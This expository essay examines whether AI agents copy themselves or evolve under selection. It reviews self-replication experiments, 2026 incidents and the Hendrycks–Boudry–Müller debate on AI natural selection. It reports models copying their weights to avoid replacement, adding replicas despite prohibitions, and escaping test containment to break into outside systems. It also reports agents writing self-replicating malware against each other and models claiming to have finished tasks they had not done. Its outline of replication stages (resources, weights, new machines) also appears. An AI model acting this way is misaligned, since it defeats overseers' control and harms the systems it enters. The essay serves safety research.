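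The two sides argued about this on Facebook, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. Russell described a simple mathematical model in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human may switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. If there is a 1% chance that the human will switch the robot off, a robot that leaves the human alone delivers the coffee 99% of the time, while one that presses the button always delivers it. Pressing the button is therefore the best choice, however small the chance of being switched off.

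If the button instead made a backup copy of the robot that could finish the delivery, the robot would press that button too. But this result assumes that pressing the button has no downside. If making the copy meant losing 2% of the value of the coffee, the robot would accept the 1% risk and make no copy.

LeCun replied that the robot's reason to survive disappears once it has brought the coffee, and that designers would have to be extremely foolish to give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, which he compared to building cars without brakes. Zador argued that the drastic solution is only one of many, and usually a poor one, because people would retaliate. Russell answered that companies already give powerful systems the wrong goals, and used Facebook as his example. LeCun had just mentioned that Facebook no longer maximized clicks, and Russell took this as proof that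 the original goal had been wrong.

Zador and LeCun show that intelligence alone does not make a machine want survival or offspring for their own sake. Selection among AI systems might instil such wants later, but that is a separate dispute. Russell shows that a machine can have a reason to protect itself without wanting survival for its own sake. His model proves this for one artificial case but does not establish how often real systems reason this way. The deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, who moderated the exchange, concluded that the real disagreement was over whether people can reliably give machines the right goals.

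LeCun also noted in 2019 that essentially no AI system was autonomous, and that systems simply carried out what they had learned in training. That no longer holds. By 2026, AI agents were working for hours at a time on real computers and choosing their own steps, so researchers can observe what they do.

### Three reasons a model might copy itself

A language model that copies itself without being told to may be doing so as a means of completing its task, as Omohundro predicted. If so, it should stop once copying no longer helps, or once a method that uses fewer resources works as well.

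The model may instead be imitating what it has read. Its training text includes many stories in which a computer tries to avoid being switched off. *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)* discusses the best-known case, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that pleads for its life as an astronaut disconnects it. A model placed in a similar scene may continue the story in the usual way, whether or not copying itself would achieve anything. If so, its behaviour should change when researchers remove the resemblance to fiction but keep the practical situation the same.

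The last possibility is that copying is a goal in itself for the model. We should then expect the model to copy itself during many unrelated tasks, even when the copies hinder its work and nothing in the situation resembles a story.

In a 2024 experiment reported in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, Meinke and colleagues gave models a goal and let them find notes saying that a model with a different goal was about to replace them. Some models, including Claude 3 Opus, copied what looked like their own weights to another server. This fits Omohundro's argument, since copying would have protected the goal. But many stories feature a machine that discovers a plan to replace it and escapes, so the models may have been imitating such stories. It can be hard to tell which explanation is right.

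### Replicas on a cluster

Later tests used situations less like fiction. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, gave AI agents ordinary maintenance work on a cluster, a group of computers that run online services together. When demand for a service rises, its operators start more instances of it, called replicas. Each agent learned that it was itself one of these services, and it had permission to start and stop instances. The instructions did not mention replication.

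In the first test, the agent's service was receiving too many requests, and the agent had to bring the load back to a healthy level. In the second, an automatic process kept removing instances of the service, and the agent had to keep the service available. Zhang and colleagues tested 21 models, counting twice the three they ran both with and without extended reasoning. Each did ten trials per test.

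Adding replicas is a normal response to heavy load, so Zhang and colleagues needed to separate reasonable from excessive copying. Their overuse rate is the share of trials in which the agent created more replicas than the task required:

overuse rate = (trials with more replicas than required) / (all trials)

A second measure, the aggregate overuse count, adds up the replicas from all ten trials. On the load test, Claude Sonnet 4 had a count of 20. It added two replicas in every trial, which brought the service to the three the task required, so its overuse rate was zero. Qwen-2.5-72b, an open-weight model, had a count of 66 and an overuse rate of 100%. Both models replicated in every trial, so a test that recorded only whether they could replicate would have given them the same result.

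Zhang and colleagues also combine the measures into a risk score between 0 and 1:

risk = (share of trials with replication) × (0.5 × overuse rate + 0.5 × overuse count, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1)

Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.05 on the load test and 0.95 on the second test, while Qwen-2.5-72b dropped from 1.00 to zero. The scores of several other models changed almost as much.

| Model | Overuse rate under heavy load | Overuse rate when instances were being removed |
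|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72b | 100% | 0% |
| QwQ-32b | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 60% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10% | 80% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 90% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than half of the agents have a pronounced tendency toward uncontrolled self-replication. Fourteen of the 21 overused replicas in at least half of their trials on one test or the other, but only one of them, a version of Qwen3-32b, did so on both. A drive to reproduce should have appeared on both tests, so these results look more like agents handling two different tasks in different ways.

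The word "uncontrolled" is also too strong. The instructions didn't specify how many replicas were enough, and a cautious human engineer might well have added a few to spare. In the second test, the agents had orders to keep the service running while something was shutting it down, so starting new instances was an obvious way to obey. Zhang and colleagues even counted an agent as successful if it set up a new, separate group of instances, which they call an escape.

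The replicas were service instances on machines that the agents had permission to use, and no model left the cluster. Replicas of open-weight models included the weights, but with closed models such as Claude, the agent copied only its program and settings. The new instance then sent its requests to the same model on the company's servers.

Some of the overuse may come from haste rather than a wish for copies. In one reasoning record, a small Qwen model had doubled its replicas from one to two but saw no improvement. It considered that the new replica might not be ready yet or that the readings might be out of date, and decided to check before adding more. With reasoning switched off, the same model tended to add more replicas immediately. Its overuse rate was 70% without reasoning and 50% with it, a difference of only two trials out of ten.

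Zhang and colleagues then changed the load test's instructions to forbid agents from using or interfering with the cluster's resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped replicating, and o4-mini's replication rate fell from 90% to 20%. Zhang and colleagues write that the Claude models complied perfectly, but their own figures show that Claude Sonnet 4 still added replicas in all ten trials, though never more than the task required. Qwen3-32b without reasoning added replicas in nine. Ignoring an explicit prohibition is more worrying than adding too many replicas when no limit was set.

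In another variation, the agents learned that if they failed, they would be shut down and replaced by another agent. o4-mini then replicated in three trials instead of two and overused in two instead of none. Zhang and colleagues see a concerning tendency to disregard limits when survival is at stake, but an increase of one or two trials is far too small to show that. The other three models replicated no more often than before.

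### Agents at cross purposes

Anthropic's study of August 2026 includes an experiment in which agents released self-replicating code against each other. Three instances of the same model each had to rewrite one program in a different programming language. All three worked on the same copy for four hours, and at first none knew about the others. Anthropic based the set-up on something its staff had seen in real use, but it doesn't say whether that case involved self-replicating code.

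With every model tested, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other out, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down the others' work, and disguised some of their code as another agent's. Anthropic describes the code as increasingly aggressive, self-replicating malware.

The agents wrote code that replicated itself, but Anthropic does not report that any model copied its weights or started more instances of itself. The experiment is still good evidence for part of Omohundro's argument, because nobody had asked for self-replicating code and the agents used it as a means to finish a harmless task. It also shows that copies with the same weights can become enemies when their instructions differ, as the three agents did.

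Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model. Most episodes with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 ended with one agent forcing the others out, or without any settlement. With the newer Claude Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, although some truces came only after one agent had locked out the others. In many of the successful episodes, the agents realized that their instructions conflicted, apologized, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to step in. An agent that valued self-replicating code for its own sake would have had no reason to remove it.

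### Incidents in 2026

Tests since 2023 have shown that some models can copy themselves when told to. Several of the incidents that OpenAI or Anthropic disclosed in 2026 involved agents breaking into systems without permission, but as far as is publicly known, none involved a model copying itself to another computer.

Anthropic published an assessment of four such incidents, all during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that did not contain a copy of the model. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used login details leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

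In each run, a single instance of Claude worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic found no coordination with other agents and no sign of goals beyond the assigned exercise. It also searched about 481 million records of its models' activity for similar cases and found none as severe. Anthropic's assessment does not cover an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute had reported from its own testing of Mythos 5. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, had not yet finished its own investigation.

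In July 2026, OpenAI models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet during a test, and broke into the research systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI describes this as a by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test. According to the OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), no agents left OpenAI's network. If so, the models reached other companies' systems while still running on OpenAI's machines. But the OECD entry is weak evidence because it is an AI-generated summary of news coverage.

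Agents can also leave large amounts of text online without copying themselves. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents published text there without copying or moving their models.

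OpenAI had not disclosed the episode before the researchers did. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, it said the AI community had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in late September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, so a case of self-copying could still come to light.

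## Natural selection among AI systems: the dispute since 2023

An agent that copies itself to finish a task has no reason to keep copying once the task is done. Natural selection could produce copying that continues regardless of whether any task is finished, even if no agent has a reason to copy itself.

Suppose a company rents out AI agents that customers can duplicate, along with the notes and habits each agent has accumulated. One version habitually ends its reports by offering to start a second agent for the remaining work. Some customers accept, so this version gains copies faster than the others, and its copies make the same offer. Eventually most of the agents in use have the habit. Anyone who saw only the end result might think the agents had a drive to reproduce, though nobody designed one and no agent tracks how many copies exist.

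The speed of the process depends on r, the number of copies this version leaves for each one that an ordinary version leaves. If p₀ is its share of the population at the start and p_t its share after t generations, then repeating Godfrey-Smith's formula for a single generation gives

p_t / (1 − p_t) = r^t · p₀ / (1 − p₀)

Suppose customers copy this version 10% more often than the rest (r = 1.1), and it starts at 1% of the population, or one copy to every 99 others. It reaches half when 1.1^t = 99, which takes about 48 generations. Its share is only 9% after 24 generations but 91% after 72, so the habit stays fairly rare for a long time and then spreads to most of the population.

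Suppose the company dislikes the habit and retires a fifth of this version's copies in each generation. The relative rate becomes 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88, and after 48 generations the version makes up about 0.002% of the population. Retiring one copy in eleven would have been enough to stop its spread. But the company can retire only the copies it recognizes. If one in a thousand of them words its offer in a way that the company's check misses, that variant still grows at a rate of 1.1 and makes up half the population after about 121 generations, so the company has only delayed the habit.

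How long this takes depends on what counts as a generation. With a new release every three months, 48 generations take twelve years, but if agents copied themselves every hour, 48 generations would take two days.

### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that natural selection is likely to shape AI as a whole. His two main premises are that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both are true, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, even if some developers build altruistic ones, because the selfish systems will outcompete them.

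Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by rivals, because the mothers then mate again sooner. A lion that cared for all cubs would have fewer of his own, so a gene for such care would not last. Hendrycks writes that an AI that automates a task and leaves someone without a job is often behaving selfishly without intending to. The power looms that displaced hand weavers were also selfish in this sense, so a machine can be selfish without resisting being switched off.

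To support the first premise, Hendrycks argues that AI will meet Lewontin's three conditions. He expects variation because companies, armies and individuals want different things from AI, and because a group of different models tends to be more accurate than a single one. Inheritance, which he calls retention, requires only that each version resemble the one before, so strictly speaking nothing has to reproduce. Developers can achieve this resemblance by modifying an existing model or by training a new one from scratch with a successful design and the same data.

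Some versions will also spread further than others. A system can spread because it is useful, but also because it merely seems useful, is inconvenient to switch off, or gains influence over its users. Hendrycks imagines one company that tells its AI never to break the law and another that tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI has every option the first has, plus some illegal ones, so it will tend to get better results for its owner.

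These conditions could hold even if people kept firm control, so Hendrycks's argument also depends on the claim that competition will weaken that control. In his scenario, companies check their AI carefully at first, then stop checking to save money after months without a serious mistake. Companies that refuse to let AI make decisions lose business to companies that allow it. As evidence that control has begun to weaken, he points out that people could inspect the rules that Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed, while later systems learned their own methods and language models acquired abilities that their developers had not predicted.

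The second premise has well-known exceptions, because animals evolve to help relatives and others who can return the favour. Hendrycks doubts that either exception would protect people from more capable AI systems, which would not be related to people and might eventually need nothing from them.

One of his own examples shows that selection can meet all three conditions and still benefit people. Web browsers vary, inherit features from earlier versions and spread at different rates, and Google Chrome displaced Internet Explorer largely because users found Internet Explorer slow and unreliable. The argument therefore depends mostly on whether competition will stop people from choosing well.

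### Wild and domesticated

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfish AI follows. They use a framework from Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book, in which a process can be more or less Darwinian.

Godfrey-Smith places every evolving population along several dimensions. One is how accurately offspring copy their parents. Another is whether small changes usually have small effects on an individual's success, which lets a population improve gradually. A third is how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck, such as a seed landing on good soil. A fourth is how far reproduction is confined to specialized parts, such as eggs and sperm.

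Most animals are clear cases of Darwinian evolution on these measures. Slime moulds are less clear because they have no clear division between reproductive and other cells. Empires are marginal cases, since they can outgrow each other without having anything that counts as offspring. Most computer viruses are also marginal because they multiply without mutating. The same is true of an AI model that makes only exact copies, which Hintze found do not evolve.

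Boudry and Friederich compare AI with evolution in the wild on further dimensions, three of which the table shows.

| | Typical evolution in the wild | AI development so far |
|---|---|---|
| New variants | Small random changes | Deliberate changes, some of them very large |
| Inheritance | From parents | From earlier models, rivals' products and published research |
| Selection | Nobody chooses | Developers, customers and regulators choose |

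Boudry and Friederich consider the last row the most important. Since people control which AI models get copied, the models count as domesticated in the usual biological sense. They argue that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He uses a broad sense that includes dog breeding to show that AI meets the three conditions, but relies on what selection does in the wild to predict selfishness. But breeders have made many kinds of dog obedient and gentle, partly by killing dogs that attacked people or preventing them from breeding. Hendrycks writes in an appendix that the difference between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the difference doesn't affect whether a population evolves, but they argue that it greatly affects which traits evolve.

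This is a sound objection to inferring selfishness from the three conditions. It doesn't show that domesticated AI would be safe, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge. People have also bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to be as lethal as possible while keeping complete control over which ones it copied.

They also dispute that competition must make a technology more dangerous. Airlines compete for passengers, yet flying has become much safer. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements that followed contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer under strict regulation.

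The comparison with airlines works only if customers and regulators can tell a safe product from a dangerous one. Plane crashes are widely reported, but someone who gets a confident wrong answer from an AI may never find out. Selection could then favour models that seem reliable over models that are reliable, as Hendrycks feared. Boudry and Friederich consider whether an AI might pretend to be docile to pass its tests. They reply that such an AI would already have to be selfish, so the pretence cannot explain where the selfishness came from. This is a fair answer to the worry about scheming, but a model can still benefit when people misjudge it, even if it isn't scheming.

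Developers also understand little of what happens inside a neural network. Boudry and Friederich concede this and compare developers to the farmers who bred crops before anyone understood genetics. Those farmers still controlled breeding and mostly got what they wanted, although potatoes sometimes turned out poisonous.

### What training selects

The engineer Eric Drexler seems to have developed many of the same ideas independently. *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (Drexler, 2025) starts from how AI systems are trained. In nature, selection acts on whole organisms, and those that die before breeding leave no descendants, so every mental ability in animals evolved in bodies that had to survive. In training, a program adjusts a model's weights to reduce its errors on some task, and developers choose designs, data and training methods by how well the resulting models perform. None of these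 steps ordinarily rewards a system for continuing to exist.

AI development differs from natural selection in other ways too. An animal that dies before reproducing contributes nothing to later generations, but a poor intermediate version of a model does contribute, because the next adjustment starts from it. Developers can also copy a good idea from an unrelated model, whereas bats had to evolve wings separately from birds. It is also often unclear what would count as the surviving individual. A single AI product may use dozens of models for brief, separate jobs, and many copies of a system can pool what they learn, so that knowledge lasts without any copy having to preserve itself.

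Drexler concludes that AI systems are more like domestic animals than wild ones. He allows that survival drives could arise in some circumstances, for instance from some kinds of reinforcement learning, from economic pressure, or because language models learn from text by people who want to live. But he is more concerned that selection will make AI extremely good at giving people what they appear to want, just as selection produced social media feeds that hold people's attention and leave them worse off. Hendrycks also expects selection to favour systems that please people without necessarily helping them. They disagree about whether selection is also likely to produce systems that protect their own existence.

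Drexler's argument is most convincing about training, where developers decide what to reward. It covers less of what happens after release if an agent keeps notes, revises its own instructions and passes both on when somebody copies it. The agents that offered to start a second agent could acquire and spread that habit in this way, even if no developer had rewarded it in training.

### Evolvable AI

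In *Evolvable AI*, published in April 2026 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), the biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels warn that AI systems may soon become able to undergo Darwinian evolution, including in how they learn and where they run. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the standard of success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. Experiments such as Tierra fit the ecosystem scenario, except that they were confined to one computer, and they very readily produced parasites and cheats.

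Boudry and Friederich had drawn nearly the same distinction, but Müller and colleagues find it much less reassuring. Farmers selected cows for milk and wheat for grain, and neither trait made the cows or the wheat harder to manage. Developers select AI for intelligence, which may reduce the advantage that lets people stay in control. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that imperfect control over reproduction will select most strongly for whatever escapes it. Antibiotics have selected for resistant bacteria in this way, and the company's check in the example above selected for the one variant it missed.

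An evolving AI could harm people without being smarter than they are. The rabies virus has no brain, but it has evolved to manipulate the mammals it infects. Müller and colleagues therefore think AGI may be the wrong milestone. They suggest that a more critical one may be the level of complexity at which evolving AI can become still more complex, a threshold much like the one von Neumann looked for.

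They also expect AI to evolve faster than living things because it could add abilities in a "plug-and-play" way. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this to bacteria, which can become resistant to an antibiotic by taking up a gene from an unrelated strain. A language model could similarly work out which functions it needed to survive and replicate, then find code that provides them. Developers already share adapters, small add-on files that change how a model behaves, and merge the weights of different models. Müller and colleagues would treat adapters and weights as genetic material.

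Borrowing ready-made parts would speed up evolution but also make it less blind, because a model that searched for code to help it replicate would already be pursuing replication as a goal. Selection might explain how that goal arose or spread, but the model's own planning would explain what it did next. Boudry and Friederich similarly argue that AI systems that improve themselves would be directing their own evolution, much as breeders direct the evolution of plants and animals.

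The largest claim in *Evolvable AI* is that such systems could bring about a new major transition in evolution, a "Life 2.0". Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith had earlier used the term "major transition" for changes in the units that evolve, such as the joining of single cells into multicellular organisms. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry now warns of a transition in which AI replaces people or at least dominates them. The digital experiments are good evidence that selfish replicators evolve where programs can reproduce freely. The dispute that followed was mostly about how close today's AI is to having that freedom, a question on which the experiments provide no evidence.

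### "Domesticated, not feral"

Boudry published his answer in May 2026, in Quillette as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* and on his own website. He then condensed it into a letter to PNAS, "Domesticated, not feral". In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but thinks AI is further from it than Müller and colleagues suggest.

They had cited the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step toward an ecosystem. It picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests the result. Boudry points out that people chose the tests, which consist of fixing software bugs and solving programming problems, and that the test results largely determine which agents have offspring. No agent reproduces outside the experiment. He is right that this is breeding, even though most of the process is automated.

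Open-weight models are a harder case. Müller and colleagues say that their spread looks more like ecology than husbandry. Even if the original developer selects for docility, later users may select for holding people's attention or getting past filters. Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of medieval farmers shaped their crops without a common plan. Because people want different things, he expects them to pull AI in many directions rather than toward a single selfish type. He compares someone who breeds a harmful AI to a tobacco company that makes cigarettes more addictive.

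Victims suffer the same harm whether a selfish replicator or a greedy company causes it, but the remedy differs. A tobacco company will respond if a government fines it or changes the law it operates under, but the government has nobody to fine if no person is choosing to do the harm.

Boudry also denies that greater intelligence makes a system harder to control, noting that chess programs far surpass every human player and remain perfectly manageable. But chess programs are weak evidence here, as in the dispute over Omohundro's argument, because they can only choose chess moves.

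Boudry does think it plausible that some AI systems will go feral one day, through an accident or deliberate release, and that they would be very hard to eradicate. He expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, and observes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. One reason is that parasites need their hosts to survive. Competitors don't need each other, and Boudry acknowledges that early humans drove several large animals to extinction. An escaped AI would depend on computers and electricity that people maintain, so at first it would be more like a parasite than a competitor.

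In July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argued in *Reply to Boudry* that breeders will be able to judge complex AI systems only by how the systems behave, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They cite experiments in which models copied themselves, some without being explicitly asked. They do not attribute the copying to evolution, but they think it could lead to an uncontrolled ecosystem. Because the possible harm includes the collapse of society, they want governments to act before the danger is certain.

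In *What Does AI Want?*, published on his website, Boudry replies that for thousands of years breeders judged animals only by appearance and behaviour. He also objects that precaution can itself do harm, as when opposition to nuclear power led countries to burn more coal and gas, although he would support a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. His point about breeders shows that people can domesticate what they don't understand, but it doesn't address rare failures, which matter more in a widely used AI than in a sheep.

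His other main point is that a language model cannot deceive anyone for its own benefit, because its future spread does not depend on whether the deception succeeds. In biology, he argues, someone or something must benefit from deception, even if only a moth's genes. This goes too far, because if users prefer a model that flatters them, and its developer trains the next model on their ratings, then misleading answers do affect what the next model inherits. Developers do usually retrain a model when they notice it deceiving people, which selects against deception that they can detect.

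### Humans and AI as one unit

Others in this debate describe AI as evolving either under human control or in competition with people. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey considers whether humans and AI might come to evolve together as a single unit. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), which presents a paper by Rainey and Michael Hochberg, compares this possibility to the origin of complex cells, when separate microbes joined and began to reproduce as one.

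Rainey's 2023 paper *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* described how such a transition could happen. People and their AI devices would have to keep adapting to each other in ways that affected how well they survived and reproduced, and parents would have to copy the contents of their devices to their children's. He called the transition "imminently realizable". His 2026 work is more cautious. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?*, it sets out how biologists could recognize such a transition. Combinations of people and AI would have to vary, reproduce and pass on their organization, so that selection acted on the combination as a whole.

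If many families handed down a digital assistant that had learned from several generations, and families with one kind of assistant raised more children than the others, selection would favour that kind. Such an assistant would spread only when the family did, so it might evolve to encourage human reproduction, perhaps by pressing people to have larger families than they wanted. It would gain little from copying itself in other ways.

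But this would be very slow. If human generations last 25 years, a combination with a 10% advantage would take about 1,200 years to grow from 1% of families to half. By then, companies would presumably have redesigned the assistants many times, and parents might decline to pass on an old one. Rainey's conditions are useful for telling whether such a merger has happened, but selection among the AI systems themselves could be much faster.

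### Commercial, open-weight and escaped models

Commercial models with secret weights fit the domestication account best. The developer decides which model to run and what to train next, and all running copies of a model have identical weights. The developer can also withdraw a version it dislikes, as the company in the example did when it retired a fifth of its copies. The main weakness is that the developer has to notice what is wrong, and customers may reward the behaviour it ought to remove.

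Open-weight models are a more mixed case. People retrain them, merge them and pass the results on, which produces plenty of inherited variation, and the original developer cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. But a person still decides to make nearly every copy. Some domestic animals are also only partly under human control. Most house cats choose their own mates, so Boudry and Friederich call their domestication incomplete at best. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, argue more generally that domestic species have arisen from a wider range of relationships than human control alone. Open-weight models can likewise adapt to what people want even though nobody controls the whole population.

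People would no longer control the breeding of a model that had escaped and was copying itself without permission. But it would evolve only if its copies changed in ways that their own copies inherited, for example by rewriting their instructions, saving new tools or retraining themselves. It would also start with the character its training had given it. As one reader of Boudry's essay on the brooms pointed out, feral dogs still wag their tails because they descend from animals that people bred.

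Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, list five properties that would show such a change under way in any of these settings:

- The system can start new instances of itself.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or other features persist and pass to later instances.
- Something varies those features, such as retraining or self-modification.
- Some variants do better than others, whether through customers' choices, test scores or evading removal.
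- The system can act on the outside world, for example through a web browser or rented computers.

Many AI agents already have some of these properties. Breeding differs from wild selection in who decides which variants continue, and the list doesn't capture that difference, since a carefully supervised breeding programme could have all five properties. A commercial model could move from breeding to wild selection without escaping if its developer let AI systems choose their own successors and stopped reviewing the choices. An open-weight model could do so if someone set up agents that earned money online, rented their own servers and started a modified copy whenever they could afford one. The agents that spent the largest share of their income on copies would then tend to become more common, unless the spending made them worse at earning.

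## Tests of whether models can copy themselves: from 2023

The first item on Rana and Singh's list is a system's ability to start new instances of itself. Researchers have tested language models for this ability since 2023, nearly always by telling the model to copy itself or by giving it part of the task. These tests therefore measure capability, whereas Zhang and colleagues studied copying that nobody had requested. Researchers also gave the models very different amounts of help, so models with similar success rates can have completed tasks of very different difficulty.

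### The 2023 evaluation

The first widely used definition came from METR, which was then called ARC Evals. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) named the ability autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). A system has it to the extent that it can do all of the following without help:

- earn money, perhaps by freelancing or by committing crimes online
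- get more computing power, either by paying for it or in some other way
- install its own weights, and the program that lets it act, on new machines, and improve itself
- notice when a strategy is failing and switch to another

A model can meet this definition without being able to escape from its developer. Kinniment and colleagues left escape out because someone might leak or steal the weights, and they wanted to know how dangerous the model would be if that happened. They worried that nobody could reliably estimate the most harm a model might do once it could multiply outside human control, since the estimate would have to include what thousands or millions of copies could achieve over years.

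Researchers built four agents from versions of GPT-4 and Claude and gave each one 12 tasks, all chosen to be easier than autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). The easiest task was to find a password in a set of files, and one of the hardest was to adapt an open-weight model to handle longer texts. For most tasks, the researchers supplied the accounts the agent needed.

When an agent declined a task, a person replaced the refusal with a statement that the agent would make a plan, and it continued from there. One agent's standing instructions also gave it the ultimate goal of controlling as many resources as possible. These methods make sense in a test of ability, but the agents' behaviour is therefore no evidence of what GPT-4 or Claude would have done if left alone.

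The best agent, which used GPT-4, completed 4 of the 12 tasks. The four agents together completed 9 out of 48, and none of them set up another language model on a rented server. They often got stuck in loops or invented results. One agent mistakenly researched someone with the same name as the right person. Another, asked to ensure its own program always restarted after a crash, issued a command that would have shut the program down if it had been running on that machine.

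Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from capable of ARA, but that their tests could not rule it out for the next generation of models. The released version of GPT-4 had already completed a few more tasks than an earlier version, after extra training unrelated to replication. The results are now mainly of historical interest, but the definition of ARA is still useful for judging later claims.

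### Copying on request at Fudan University

In December 2024, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai published *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They told agents built on two open-weight models to replicate themselves on the computer the agents were already using, and neither model ever refused. A trial succeeded if a separate, working copy was running at the end. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in 5 of 10 trials and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B in 9 of 10. With so few trials, the difference between the two could easily be due to chance.

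Some of the failures show that the agents did not always understand that they needed a language model to run. In one trial, an agent suspected that its own language model was interfering with the copy, so it shut the model down and ended its own run. The Llama agent sometimes did not realize that the copy would need a language model, and once it started a dummy program and treated that as the copy's language model.

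Pan and colleagues also report that an agent avoided being shut down by copying itself first. The idea came from the researchers, who had added code that detected the coming shutdown and ordered the agent to replicate.

The main objection to the study is that the task was easy. The agent started in the folder that held its own weights and start-up programs, and it did not have to gain access to another machine or pay for one. The agent attempted only part of ARA as Kinniment and colleagues define it. The researchers had first seen agents copy compressed versions of the models to a second computer on a local network, but for safety they ran the trials they counted on a single isolated machine.

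Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) made the task harder in their next study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, which tested 32 models with ten trials each. The copy now had to run in a separate container, a walled-off part of a computer that behaves much like a machine of its own. The agent had to request the container, move its weights and program into it, find out which software was missing, and get everything running within 40 minutes or two hours, depending on the model's size.

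Eleven of the 32 models succeeded at least once. The highest success rate was 70%, so Qwen 2.5 72B, which had reached 90% in the easier test, reached at most 70% here. A version of Qwen with 14 billion weights, small enough for a mid-range personal computer, succeeded in 3 of 10 trials. More capable models generally did better. Success had a correlation of 0.69 with a model's score on a general benchmark, and no model with an average score below 39 out of 100 succeeded.

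This test was still easier than copying would be in the outside world. The instructions included the address and passkey for the service that handed out containers, and the new container was on the same physical server as the old one. Outside the test, an agent would have to find a suitable computer and either pay for it or break into it.

Pan and colleagues contrast their results with those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had reported that their models could do only a few of the tasks involved. They suspect that the companies' tests did not bring out the models' full abilities. That may be true, but the tasks also differed. OpenAI's model had to set up a Bitcoin wallet, and both companies asked their models to install Mistral-7B, a model from another developer. A Fudan agent copied a system that was already running, which may well be easier.

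### Splitting the task into parts

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) instead tested the separate abilities that replication would require. Its *RepliBench*, published in 2025, has 86 tasks in 20 families, covering four stages of replication. The source page also gives the number of tasks as 65.

| Stage | An example of a task | How models did in early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining resources | Open an account with a simulated cloud-computing company | Good at renting computers, but always failed an identity check |
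| Obtaining weights | Get a model's weights out of a protected server | Struggled with the more realistic protections |
| Running on new computers | Set up copies across several machines that can do the same in turn | Struggled |
| Persisting there | Build a system for directing a network of machines | Struggled |

AISI tested seven models. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 when only the hardest versions of the tasks counted. These scores allow ten attempts at each task, and one success is enough. If a model has a chance p of succeeding on a single attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

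P(at least one success in ten) = 1 − (1 − p)^10

The chance of at least one success in ten attempts reaches 50% when p, the chance of success on each attempt, is only about 7%. Allowing ten attempts is fair for a program that can fail without being noticed and try again, but too generous for a step such as breaking out of a guarded server, where the first failure may raise an alarm.

The models' behaviour, however, lowered their scores. Some claimed to have finished tasks they had not started, some refused after noticing that the environment was simulated, and some skipped steps that seemed unethical. The scores may therefore understate what the models could do.

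AISI designed RepliBench mainly to provide evidence that a model cannot replicate. If a model fails at a stage that replication requires, it probably can't replicate. Passing every stage separately is much weaker evidence that it can. A model with a 60% chance at each of four independent stages would get through all four only 13% of the time, and in practice it would also have to avoid being noticed throughout.

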